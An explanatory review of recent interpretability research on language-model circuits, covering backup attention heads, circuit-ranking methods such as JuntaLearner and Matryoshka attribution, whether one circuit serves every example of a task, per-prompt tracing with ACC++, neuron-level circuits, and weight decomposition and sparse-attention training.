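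The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The analyst also has to know the primaries in advance. For the name task, researchers had already identified them by hand.

The term "backup" also seems to cover heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the primaries were present. Other documented backups became more important without the primaries, and one changed from lowering the margin between two names by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured this margin after patching from a corrupted prompt, while Gong and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution, so their results are not directly comparable. Still,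 some heads probably work in parallel with the primaries, even when the primaries are working.

### Holding the backups still

In a common example from writing on causation, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks when her throw is removed. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing her throw leaves the bottle intact. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

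Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models. They patch a set of components M and pin a set of later components W to their values on the starting prompt, so that W cannot compensate:

NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

In the toy model, noising the primary P while holding the backup B at 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so P gets its full score. In GPT-2's name circuit, ordinary noising gave the backups 0.74 and the primaries 0.14. Averaging over sets of witnesses reversed the order, giving the backups 0.60 and the primaries 1.16. The backups' high score under ordinary noising shows that they were contributing even with the primaries intact, unlike the dormant backup in the toy model.

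Trying every set of components and witnesses is impractical, so the researchers built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets to test. It gives each attention head a trainable score. At each step, it adds random noise to the scores and selects the k heads with the highest results. It can also pin some later heads as witnesses. It then patches the selected heads, measures how much performance drops, and adjusts the scores to favour sets that cause larger drops.

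The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 1 in GPT-2 Small and from 142 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can expose effects that appear only when several heads fail together. Smaller sets then help separate the important heads from those that happened to be selected with them. The final ranking uses the sum of the gradients recorded during training, with a limit on the influence of any single step.

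The ranking reflects interactions between heads but does not list them. Each head gets one number, averaged over many prompts, so a reader can't see which head backs up which, or when.

### What JuntaLearner gains

The team evaluated the rankings on three models and five tasks, which gives 15 combinations. Besides faithfulness, it used two measures based on removing the circuit. Necessity, which the team calls "kill", is

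necessity = (Y₀ − Y_C) / (Y₀ − Y_all)

Y₀ is the average margin of the intact model, Y_C the margin after patching the circuit, and Y_all the margin after patching every head. A circuit scores 1 if patching it lowers the margin as much as patching every head does.

A circuit might have a high necessity score because it contains heads that the model needs for every task. Task specificity, or "net", is therefore the necessity score minus the average damage to other tasks. If patching a circuit removes 0.9 of the target effect and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 of the effects on four other tasks, its task specificity is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The team averages each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and caps scores at 1.

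| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Task specificity | Lowest task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Exact single-head noising | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

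On average, the default version of JuntaLearner barely improves on exact single-head noising, which ignores joint effects. Its lowest task-specificity score is better, at 0.21 compared with 0.12. The comparison somewhat favours JuntaLearner, because the researchers searched across 572 training runs and chose each default by its median score on the same five tasks. The tuned results benefit even more from selection.

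These averages do not test the witness idea because none of the three default settings pins any witnesses. To estimate the effect of pinning, the researchers fitted a statistical model to their training runs. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama, though the estimated changes were small compared with their uncertainty. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning improved task specificity but reduced necessity and faithfulness. Part of the reason may be that witnesses help the search find primaries, but the necessity test removes only those primaries, so the backups can compensate.

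Shrinking the sets improved all three estimated scores on every model compared with training on single heads, but again by less than one standard deviation of the estimate. The results therefore support testing heads in sets more than they support pinning witnesses, but neither gives a large average gain on these measures.

JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on a large model. On the slowest Llama task, it took 14–16 minutes, while exact noising took 97 minutes. Exact noising tests each of Llama's 1,024 heads on every prompt pair, but JuntaLearner's training time does not grow with the number of heads. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3, training was two to eight times slower than exact noising. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they provide no evidence about interactions between MLP neurons or features.

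### Why different scores favour different methods

Arora, Acharya and colleagues designed Matryoshka attribution to rank components by how well the model works when it keeps only the highest-ranked ones. At each training step, the program chooses a random budget k and gives each component a weight between 0 and 1:

α = σ(s + c)

Here s is the component's learned score, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to k. A component with weight 0.8 outputs a mix of 80% of its normal output and 20% of its output on the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k changes at every step, one training run ranks components for circuits of all sizes, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones.

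The method accounts for some interactions because it changes many components together. It scored a CPR of 5.6 on the MIB benchmark leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means some circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does.

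Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, and add that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the largest circuits, because they include almost everything. Their proposed measure, compactness, tracks how often a circuit scores the correct answer higher, and gives more weight to small circuits. Matryoshka attribution beats integrated gradients on compactness for some choices of component and is slightly worse for others.

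Another measure, CMD, penalises any difference from the full model's performance, including overshoot. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues added up 1 − CMD across twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, so higher is better and a perfect total is 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. But Matryoshka attribution did better than JuntaLearner on CPR and on the team's own faithfulness score, which caps overshoot at 1 and rewards small circuits. Its lead on CPR came mostly from overshoot, but its circuits also recovered performance at smaller sizes.

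Different ways of summarising the same measurements can reverse a result. The JuntaLearner team compared two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3. In the first, very small circuits recovered the behaviour. The second stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, then rose above the full model's performance. CPR was higher for the second curve, 1.01 to 0.94, while the team's score was higher for the first, 0.76 to 0.59.

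The two methods also train on different interventions. Matryoshka attribution patches everything outside the circuit, as researchers do to measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as they do to measure necessity. On the 15 combinations in the main experiments, Matryoshka attribution had better faithfulness than the JuntaLearner default in eight, while JuntaLearner did better on necessity in twelve and on task specificity in thirteen. Reproducing a behaviour with few components may therefore require a different circuit from disabling it without harming other tasks.

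## Does a model use the same circuit for every example of a task?

The rankings in the last section give each component one score, averaged over many prompts. That makes sense if the model handles all the prompts in the same way, but Rai and colleagues point out that the usual workflow includes no test of this. Researchers write a dataset for a task, score every edge on every example, average the scores and rank the edges. They then keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 0.8, and interpret this one circuit as the model's mechanism for the task.

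Two examples are enough to show what an average can hide.

| Edge | Score on example 1 | Score on example 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occasional | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Reversing | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

If the circuit has room for only one edge, the search keeps the steady one, even though the occasional edge has the largest effect on example 1. The reversing edge ranks last despite its large effect on both examples. The search is more likely to drop the occasional edge as its trigger becomes rarer. An edge that scores 0.9 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 0.009.

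The faithfulness target doesn't rule this out. Suppose the full model's margin in favor of the right answer is the same on every example. A circuit that reproduces this margin on 80% of the examples and has zero margin on the other 20% still scores 0.8.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues first built datasets they knew contained more than one mechanism. One dataset combined simple addition problems with entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in a given box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using EAP-IG, the gradient-based estimate described above, and kept the top 5% of edges.

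| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Its edges, however, overlap with both single-task circuits: 15% are shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

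The mixed circuits stayed reasonably faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of the nine tested with plain EAP. One exception was the same mixture of addition and entity binding on Llama, where the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore merge two mechanisms or drop one of them.

The share of the data that uses a mechanism also matters. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers mixed the indirect object task with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. When indirect object prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixed data was 88% as faithful as one built for the indirect object task alone. At 40%, the two were equally faithful. A connection that operates on one prompt in a hundred has far less weight in the average. Rai and colleagues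 warn that a search may only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use.

### Variants of a single task

To test whether a model uses the same circuit for every example of a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the kind of words. In the indirect object task, for example, they added a third name, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y".

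They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. For a circuit Cᵢ from variant i, the shortfall on variant j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j. The circuit fails to transfer if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor, which the researchers estimated from the test sets. Across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared 136 pairs of variants.

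| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. However, this overall result mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because each variant appears in several of them.

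The largest failures came from changing which item the prompt asks about. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks for the contents of one box. On Qwen, the circuit for prompts about the first object scored only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-object circuit. The eighth-object circuit did not fail on first-object prompts, where it scored 1.22 and the first-object circuit scored 0.80. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 instead of 0.80, which comes from the detailed results.) Circuits for positions further apart also overlapped less. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

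Rai and colleagues suggest that transfer may work in only one direction because one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or because the two mechanisms are distinct but share some parts. They treat only the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

### Could the failures come from the measurements?

Low transfer might instead reflect a small test set, an unlucky search or an arbitrary cut-off. To check the first possibility, Rai and colleagues calculated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from the 200 test prompts and compared the circuit's faithfulness on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 0.056 and the highest was 0.219, so sampling of test prompts cannot explain a shortfall of 0.66.

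But the floor keeps the circuit fixed, so it doesn't show how much the circuit would change if the researchers repeated the search on different prompts from the same variant. Their overlap figures suggest it would change a lot. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of edges. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Halving the data may itself lower the overlap, but an overlap of 0.55 is little evidence of a different mechanism.

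Circuits with low overlap can also transfer almost perfectly. Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for addition in words had an overlap of only 0.35, yet each scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. In Qwen, the three sequence-completion circuits shared about half their edges, but their scores differed by no more than 0.02 on any test set. One possible reason is that a model contains several small circuits that are each sufficient for the task. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) reports finding such circuits in language models by training an adjustable gate on each attention head. If so, two searches could return different circuits even when the model processes every example the same way.

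The definition of failure is also a problem because it compares a transferred circuit with the target variant's own circuit, which can be unusually good or bad. In GPT-2, the circuit for indirect object prompts with an added filler sentence worked almost equally well on its own prompts (0.56) and on ordinary ones (0.55). The pair still counts as one-way transfer because the ordinary circuit scored 0.73 on ordinary prompts. The two one-way pairs in the addition task come from shortfalls of about 0.03, which exceed the floor only because the floors for that task are so low.

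Even two of the seven strongest cases depend on this choice. Qwen's eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 on prompts about the third object. That is closer to the full model's score of 1 than the 1.08 scored by the third object's own circuit, but it counts as a failure because it is lower than 1.08. The eighth-object circuit also fails on prompts about the fourth object, where its shortfall of 0.059 is just above the floor of 0.053, but it scores almost the same there as on prompts about the eighth object.

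In the other five pairs, each circuit did worse on the other variant's prompts than on its own. Three of these pairs compare names with "Person X" labels, one in each model. In GPT-2, the circuit for names dropped from 0.73 to 0.56 on labels, and the circuit for labels dropped from 0.83 to 0.60 on names. All three models answer at least 98% of both kinds of prompt correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain the drops. A search on new prompts or a different circuit size might still narrow the gap. Rai and colleagues report the transfer counts only for circuits with 5% of the edges, and in some of their other comparisons the gap between variants closes or reverses at other sizes.

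Evidence that circuits generalise is also limited to a few tasks. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways, but those variants differ only in how much of the repeated pattern the model must match. Older work tested other kinds of generalisation. In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick reported that models reuse circuit components across tasks, and Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that circuit analyses are consistent across training and model size. Neither finding implies that every example of a task uses the same connections, because a shared component can receive different inputs on different examples.

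### Grouping the examples before the search

If a model may use several mechanisms across a dataset, a researcher can try to separate the examples before averaging. Rai and colleagues do this with a method they call data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the examples into groups and then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Their version groups examples by attribution pattern. For each example, EAP-IG scores every edge, which gives about 32,000 scores in GPT-2 Small and about a million in Llama. The program marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score and discards the exact values. It then compresses the list of marks to 20 numbers and uses k-means clustering to group examples with similar lists. The program isn't given the task or variant that an example came from.

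On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task in all three models. Within a task, the method did best on the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, where 87–100% of the examples were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. The groups' circuits were less clearly distinct than the groups themselves. Different groups' circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random grouping produced some division between variants in two pairs. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

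Rai and colleagues describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, partly because any errors in the attribution scores carry over to the groups. The grouping also depends on how many groups are used. In the tests within a task, the researchers set this to the true number of variants. An automatic rule typically produced ten groups for datasets with two or three variants.

On Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the two circuits work equally well on both kinds of sum. Different edges can score highly on two sets of examples without the model needing a different circuit for each. Finding two distinct clusters therefore does not establish that there are two mechanisms, and the circuits need testing as well as the groups.

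### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

If every prompt is traced separately, researchers don't have to decide in advance which examples belong together. Franco and Crovella (2025) developed a way to do this for attention in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest sets of earlier components, and of directions those components write in, without which the head would not have attended there. They call what these components write in those directions a signal.

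The directions come from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, so the raw attention score becomes a sum:

S(q, k) = Σₘ (x_q · uₘ) σₘ (vₘ · x_k)

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, uₘ and vₘ are the m-th query and key directions, and σₘ is the strength of that pair. Usually a few terms account for most of the sum. To allow for competition between tokens, Franco and Crovella subtract the average score of the other tokens from S. They call the result relative attention. It is easy to divide among components because it stays linear. The method needs only one run of the model, without a second prompt or a trained dictionary.

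The linear shortcut has a drawback, because a head copies according to its attention weights after the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shortcut in a method called ACC++. It first treats every pairing of an earlier component and a single direction as a candidate signal. It then estimates how much each candidate contributes to the actual attention weight, and removes candidates, starting with the largest contributor, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit. ACC++ does this on both the query side and the key side, then repeats it for each earlier head it has found.

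The threshold is a constant, set between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to. With 20 tokens and a constant of 2.5, the threshold is 0.125, while each token would get a weight of 0.05 if the head attended to all of them equally. A lower constant gives a larger circuit. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the range by looking at how attention weights are distributed in their datasets.

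ACC++ circuits are much smaller. For the indirect object task, their average number of edges dropped from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals use only one direction, and removing them often changes the model's performance while barely altering the residual stream.

### One head, two sources of information

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare indirect object prompts that differ in the order of the names and use 15 different wordings. In the usual prompt about Mary and John, the correct name comes first. Researchers call this order ABBA and the reverse order BABA. The team traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then measured how many edges and directions each pair of circuits shared.

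On the same task, GPT-2's circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording.

Typical circuits from GPT-2's two clusters shared many signals. They differed most in the input to head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output. On a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, where the answer is "Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover attended to "Kelly" because another head had written a matching signal at the end of the prompt. On an ABBA prompt, this signal cannot identify the answer, which is the first name, so the name mover relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

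This is an example of a partly shared circuit. A circuit that lists only heads would include the name mover for both orders but wouldn't show that it reads different information in each. The transfer test by Rai and colleagues gives an ambiguous result for the same two orders in GPT-2. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52, while the BABA circuit scored 0.85.

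Franco and colleagues found a similar mix of shared heads and different signals in mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, but this rests on only six pairs of languages, and the researchers call it suggestive.

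Each trace comes from a single prompt, so unlike an averaged circuit, it doesn't depend on which other prompts are in the dataset. The signal descriptions are less reliable, because one language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed the test for interpretability. ACC++ also stops at MLPs, so when an MLP writes a signal, the trace doesn't show what caused it. And although the program traced each prompt without using its template, the researchers chose the name orders, wordings and languages, so the clusters could only reveal dependence on properties that varied across those prompts.

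## Do other ways of dividing the model make conditional connections easier to find?

Whether a connection is conditional depends partly on how a researcher divides the model. For example, the unit that computes ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) responds to feature a only when b is also active. If a dictionary contains a single feature c that is active whenever a and b occur together, the connection from c to the unit works every time c is active. The condition still exists, but it now determines when c is active. A different division can therefore simplify the map of connections without simplifying the computation.

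Instead of training dictionaries, researchers have used the neurons a model already has, split its weight matrices into small pieces, and retrained it to have fewer connections. The first two methods describe the existing model, but retraining produces a new one that may work differently.

| Approach | Changes the model? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing circuits through MLP neurons | No | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
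| Describing what each MLP neuron does | No | Kimi K3, trillions of parameters |
| Splitting weight matrices into subcomponents | No | Research model, 67 million parameters |
| Retraining for sparse attention | Yes | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them at the wrong point. An MLP computes its neurons and then multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies used the entries of this mixed vector. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons during training. Nothing similar favours the entries of the output vector. When the neurons were measured before the mixing step, the circuits found were about 100 times smaller.

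The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which is how much performance remains when they ablate the circuit and keep the other neurons. The best completeness score is 0.

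The scoring method also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The researchers closed the gap with RelP, which calculates gradients after making the model linear for one prompt. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

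These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The attention heads keep running while the researchers ablate the other MLP neurons, so the test doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb. The test also ranks neurons rather than the connections between them, although RelP can calculate a weight for each connection.

Those weights can fail to show a condition. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. If the terms are 3 and 4, the activation is 12. Multiplying each term by its gradient would score both at 12, for a total of 24, so RelP halves each score to 6 to make the total match the activation. But a neuron that added 6 and 6 would get the same scores, even though setting one term to zero would reduce its activation to 6 and the Llama neuron's to 0.

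Neurons do have practical advantages. They need no extra training, and they leave no error term because they are part of the model itself. Arora and colleagues also reached the same findings without matched pairs of prompts, which helps when nobody knows enough about a behaviour to write the pairs. They repeated the Dallas and Austin case study on Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, where small sets of neurons represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

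*Do we need sparsity afterall*, a roughly 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, suggests the same conclusion. Changing small sets of neurons had large, reproducible effects that held up in comparisons with random neurons. Its author was less confident that such sets generalize across tasks or that people can understand them.

### How readable are the neurons?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are also readable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the October 2026 essay at length on his blog. Values above and below zero can mean different things for a neuron, so Cammarata treats each direction as a separate "pole." From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

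The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of examples might think they were unrelated.

Cammarata applies the same idea to a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that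 they have the V shape in common.

His results on GPT-2 XL depend heavily on what counts as a readable neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error for that estimate is usually no more than about four percentage points. But the tools and the standard have both changed, and Mowshowitz warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to the newer figures as a like-for-like improvement.

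Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still looked like mixtures to him. Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, but an observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that interpretability researchers were much more restrained.

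Part of this disagreement is about how to count a neuron's jobs. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, which found that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers could disagree about whether such a neuron has several jobs or one job with offshoots.

Inputs that seem unrelated do sometimes share a theme. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", but also to some Base64 strings (encoded text) and some Bengali. The decoded strings contained words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also pointed to "pr". However, someone who keeps looking for a common theme can often find one after the fact. A stricter test would fix the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs. The audit percentages would be more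 convincing if such a test supported them. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and his broader account a working hypothesis.

### From readable neurons to readable connections

Even if the 90% estimate is correct, it describes neurons one at a time. Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it describes a context-dependent connection. Both neurons could be labeled accurately without either label describing what they do together.

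Cammarata, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run. He suggests asking what a neuron lets through and keeps out rather than whether it has a single meaning. A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron doesn't show this. A researcher would also need to know which later connections the neuron enables or blocks, and which other neurons have to be active at the same time.

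Checking every combination is impractical because GPT-2 XL's neurons alone form about 47 billion pairs. Errors in the labels also accumulate. If the Qwen estimate applied to a circuit of 200 neurons, about 20 of them would have two functions or no known function.

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, there would still be interference. The 67-million-parameter model in the table has 12,288 MLP neurons that all write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their output directions have to overlap.

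Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as researchers explain more of a network, because each explained neuron limits the plausible explanations of the neurons around it. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, and thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. That would help with connections in particular, since a neuron's neighbours determine its effect. But he says it is highly speculative that this approach could be most of what interpretability needs, and the published percentages don't test that claim.

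### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from the weights instead of the activations. In this April 2026 paper, researchers led by Goodfire write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent c reads its input along one direction, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c. If V_c is (1, 0), U_c is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 5), the subcomponent reads 3 and writes (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term covers any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, and training keeps that term small.

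The model should need only a few subcomponents on any given input. A second neural network estimates which ones by assigning each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there wouldn't change the model's output, and 1 means that it has to stay intact. During training, the program multiplies each subcomponent with importance g by a number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A further penalty pushes the importance values towards 0.

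The output should stay the same for every permitted combination of these reductions, not only when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. This requirement matters when two subcomponents, A and B, interact.

| Relationship | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both | Must count as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel out | Output changes | Output changes | No change | Both |
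| A and B can replace each other | No change | No change | Output changes | At least one |

The researchers justify the strict rule with the cancelling pair. A method that only tested removing both parts together could discard both and miss that one was masking the other. The rule helps less when two parts can replace each other. Marking A as important and B as unimportant satisfies the rule, and the penalty on importance favours this over marking both as important, so a backup can still go unnoticed.

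There are too many combinations to test them all, so the program tests random ones and ones it optimises to do as much damage as possible. The second kind of test gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

The researchers applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 at each token. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically span several heads. For example, one query subcomponent is active on some forms of linking verbs such as "is". Together with a key subcomponent, it detects the word "it" combined with such a verb. The pair gives an interpretable condition for one attention behaviour without assigning it to a single head.

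This division makes the model's predictions considerably less accurate. The original model's prediction error is 2.71 nats. With all the subcomponents, the error is 2.72, but with only the important ones, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers apply the importance values. The original model had reached that level of error after 8–12% of its training.

The claim that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination is also only partly true, because some combinations have large effects. The researchers used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

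When each method used its standard training objective, VPD added less error than transcoders for the same number of active parts. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained all the methods on matching objectives, though the transcoders were more prone to overfitting to the objective they were trained on.

Causal importance is the most useful output for finding context-dependent connections because it varies with the input and so indicates when the model depends on each subcomponent. A subcomponent may respond strongly but have low importance because a later one suppresses its effect, so comparing response strength with importance could point to masked connections. However, the researchers count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so they would not count one that the model depends on for only one token in ten million.

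Causal importance applies to subcomponents, not to the connections between them. For connections, the researchers calculate gradient attributions and draw a graph for each prompt, and they caution that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the model's computation. A gradient reduces a nonlinear interaction to one number. For the product of 3 and 4, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 4. It would be 0 if the second factor were 0, but you can't tell that from the 4 alone. Dividing the model into subcomponents therefore gives better information about when a part matters, but using gradients to find the connections between parts has the same weakness as in other attribution graphs.

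The researchers used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it requires correctly predicting what the changed weights will do.

### Training for fewer connections

Another option is to change the model until its connections are easier to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this for attention. Ordinary attention weights can be very small but are never exactly zero, so every token an attention head can see contributes something. The researchers add a gate to each pair of tokens:

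weight = G · softmax weight, where G is 1 with probability σ(q · k) and 0 otherwise

Here σ converts the match between the query q and the key k into a probability. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction error near a chosen target. The program penalizes open gates more heavily when the error is below the target and less heavily when it is above.

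Performance fell only slightly. GPT-2's error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 with only 0.22% of its attention links still active. OLMo-7B's error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% active, and its scores on a range of benchmarks stayed largely the same. The sequences were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so these results may not hold for long documents.

The remaining circuits were much smaller. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 61 attention heads were needed to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter in the original model, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Across the tasks for both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

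Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten graphs. To account for 90% of an average edge, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours, because the program can skip closed gates, which have exactly zero effect.

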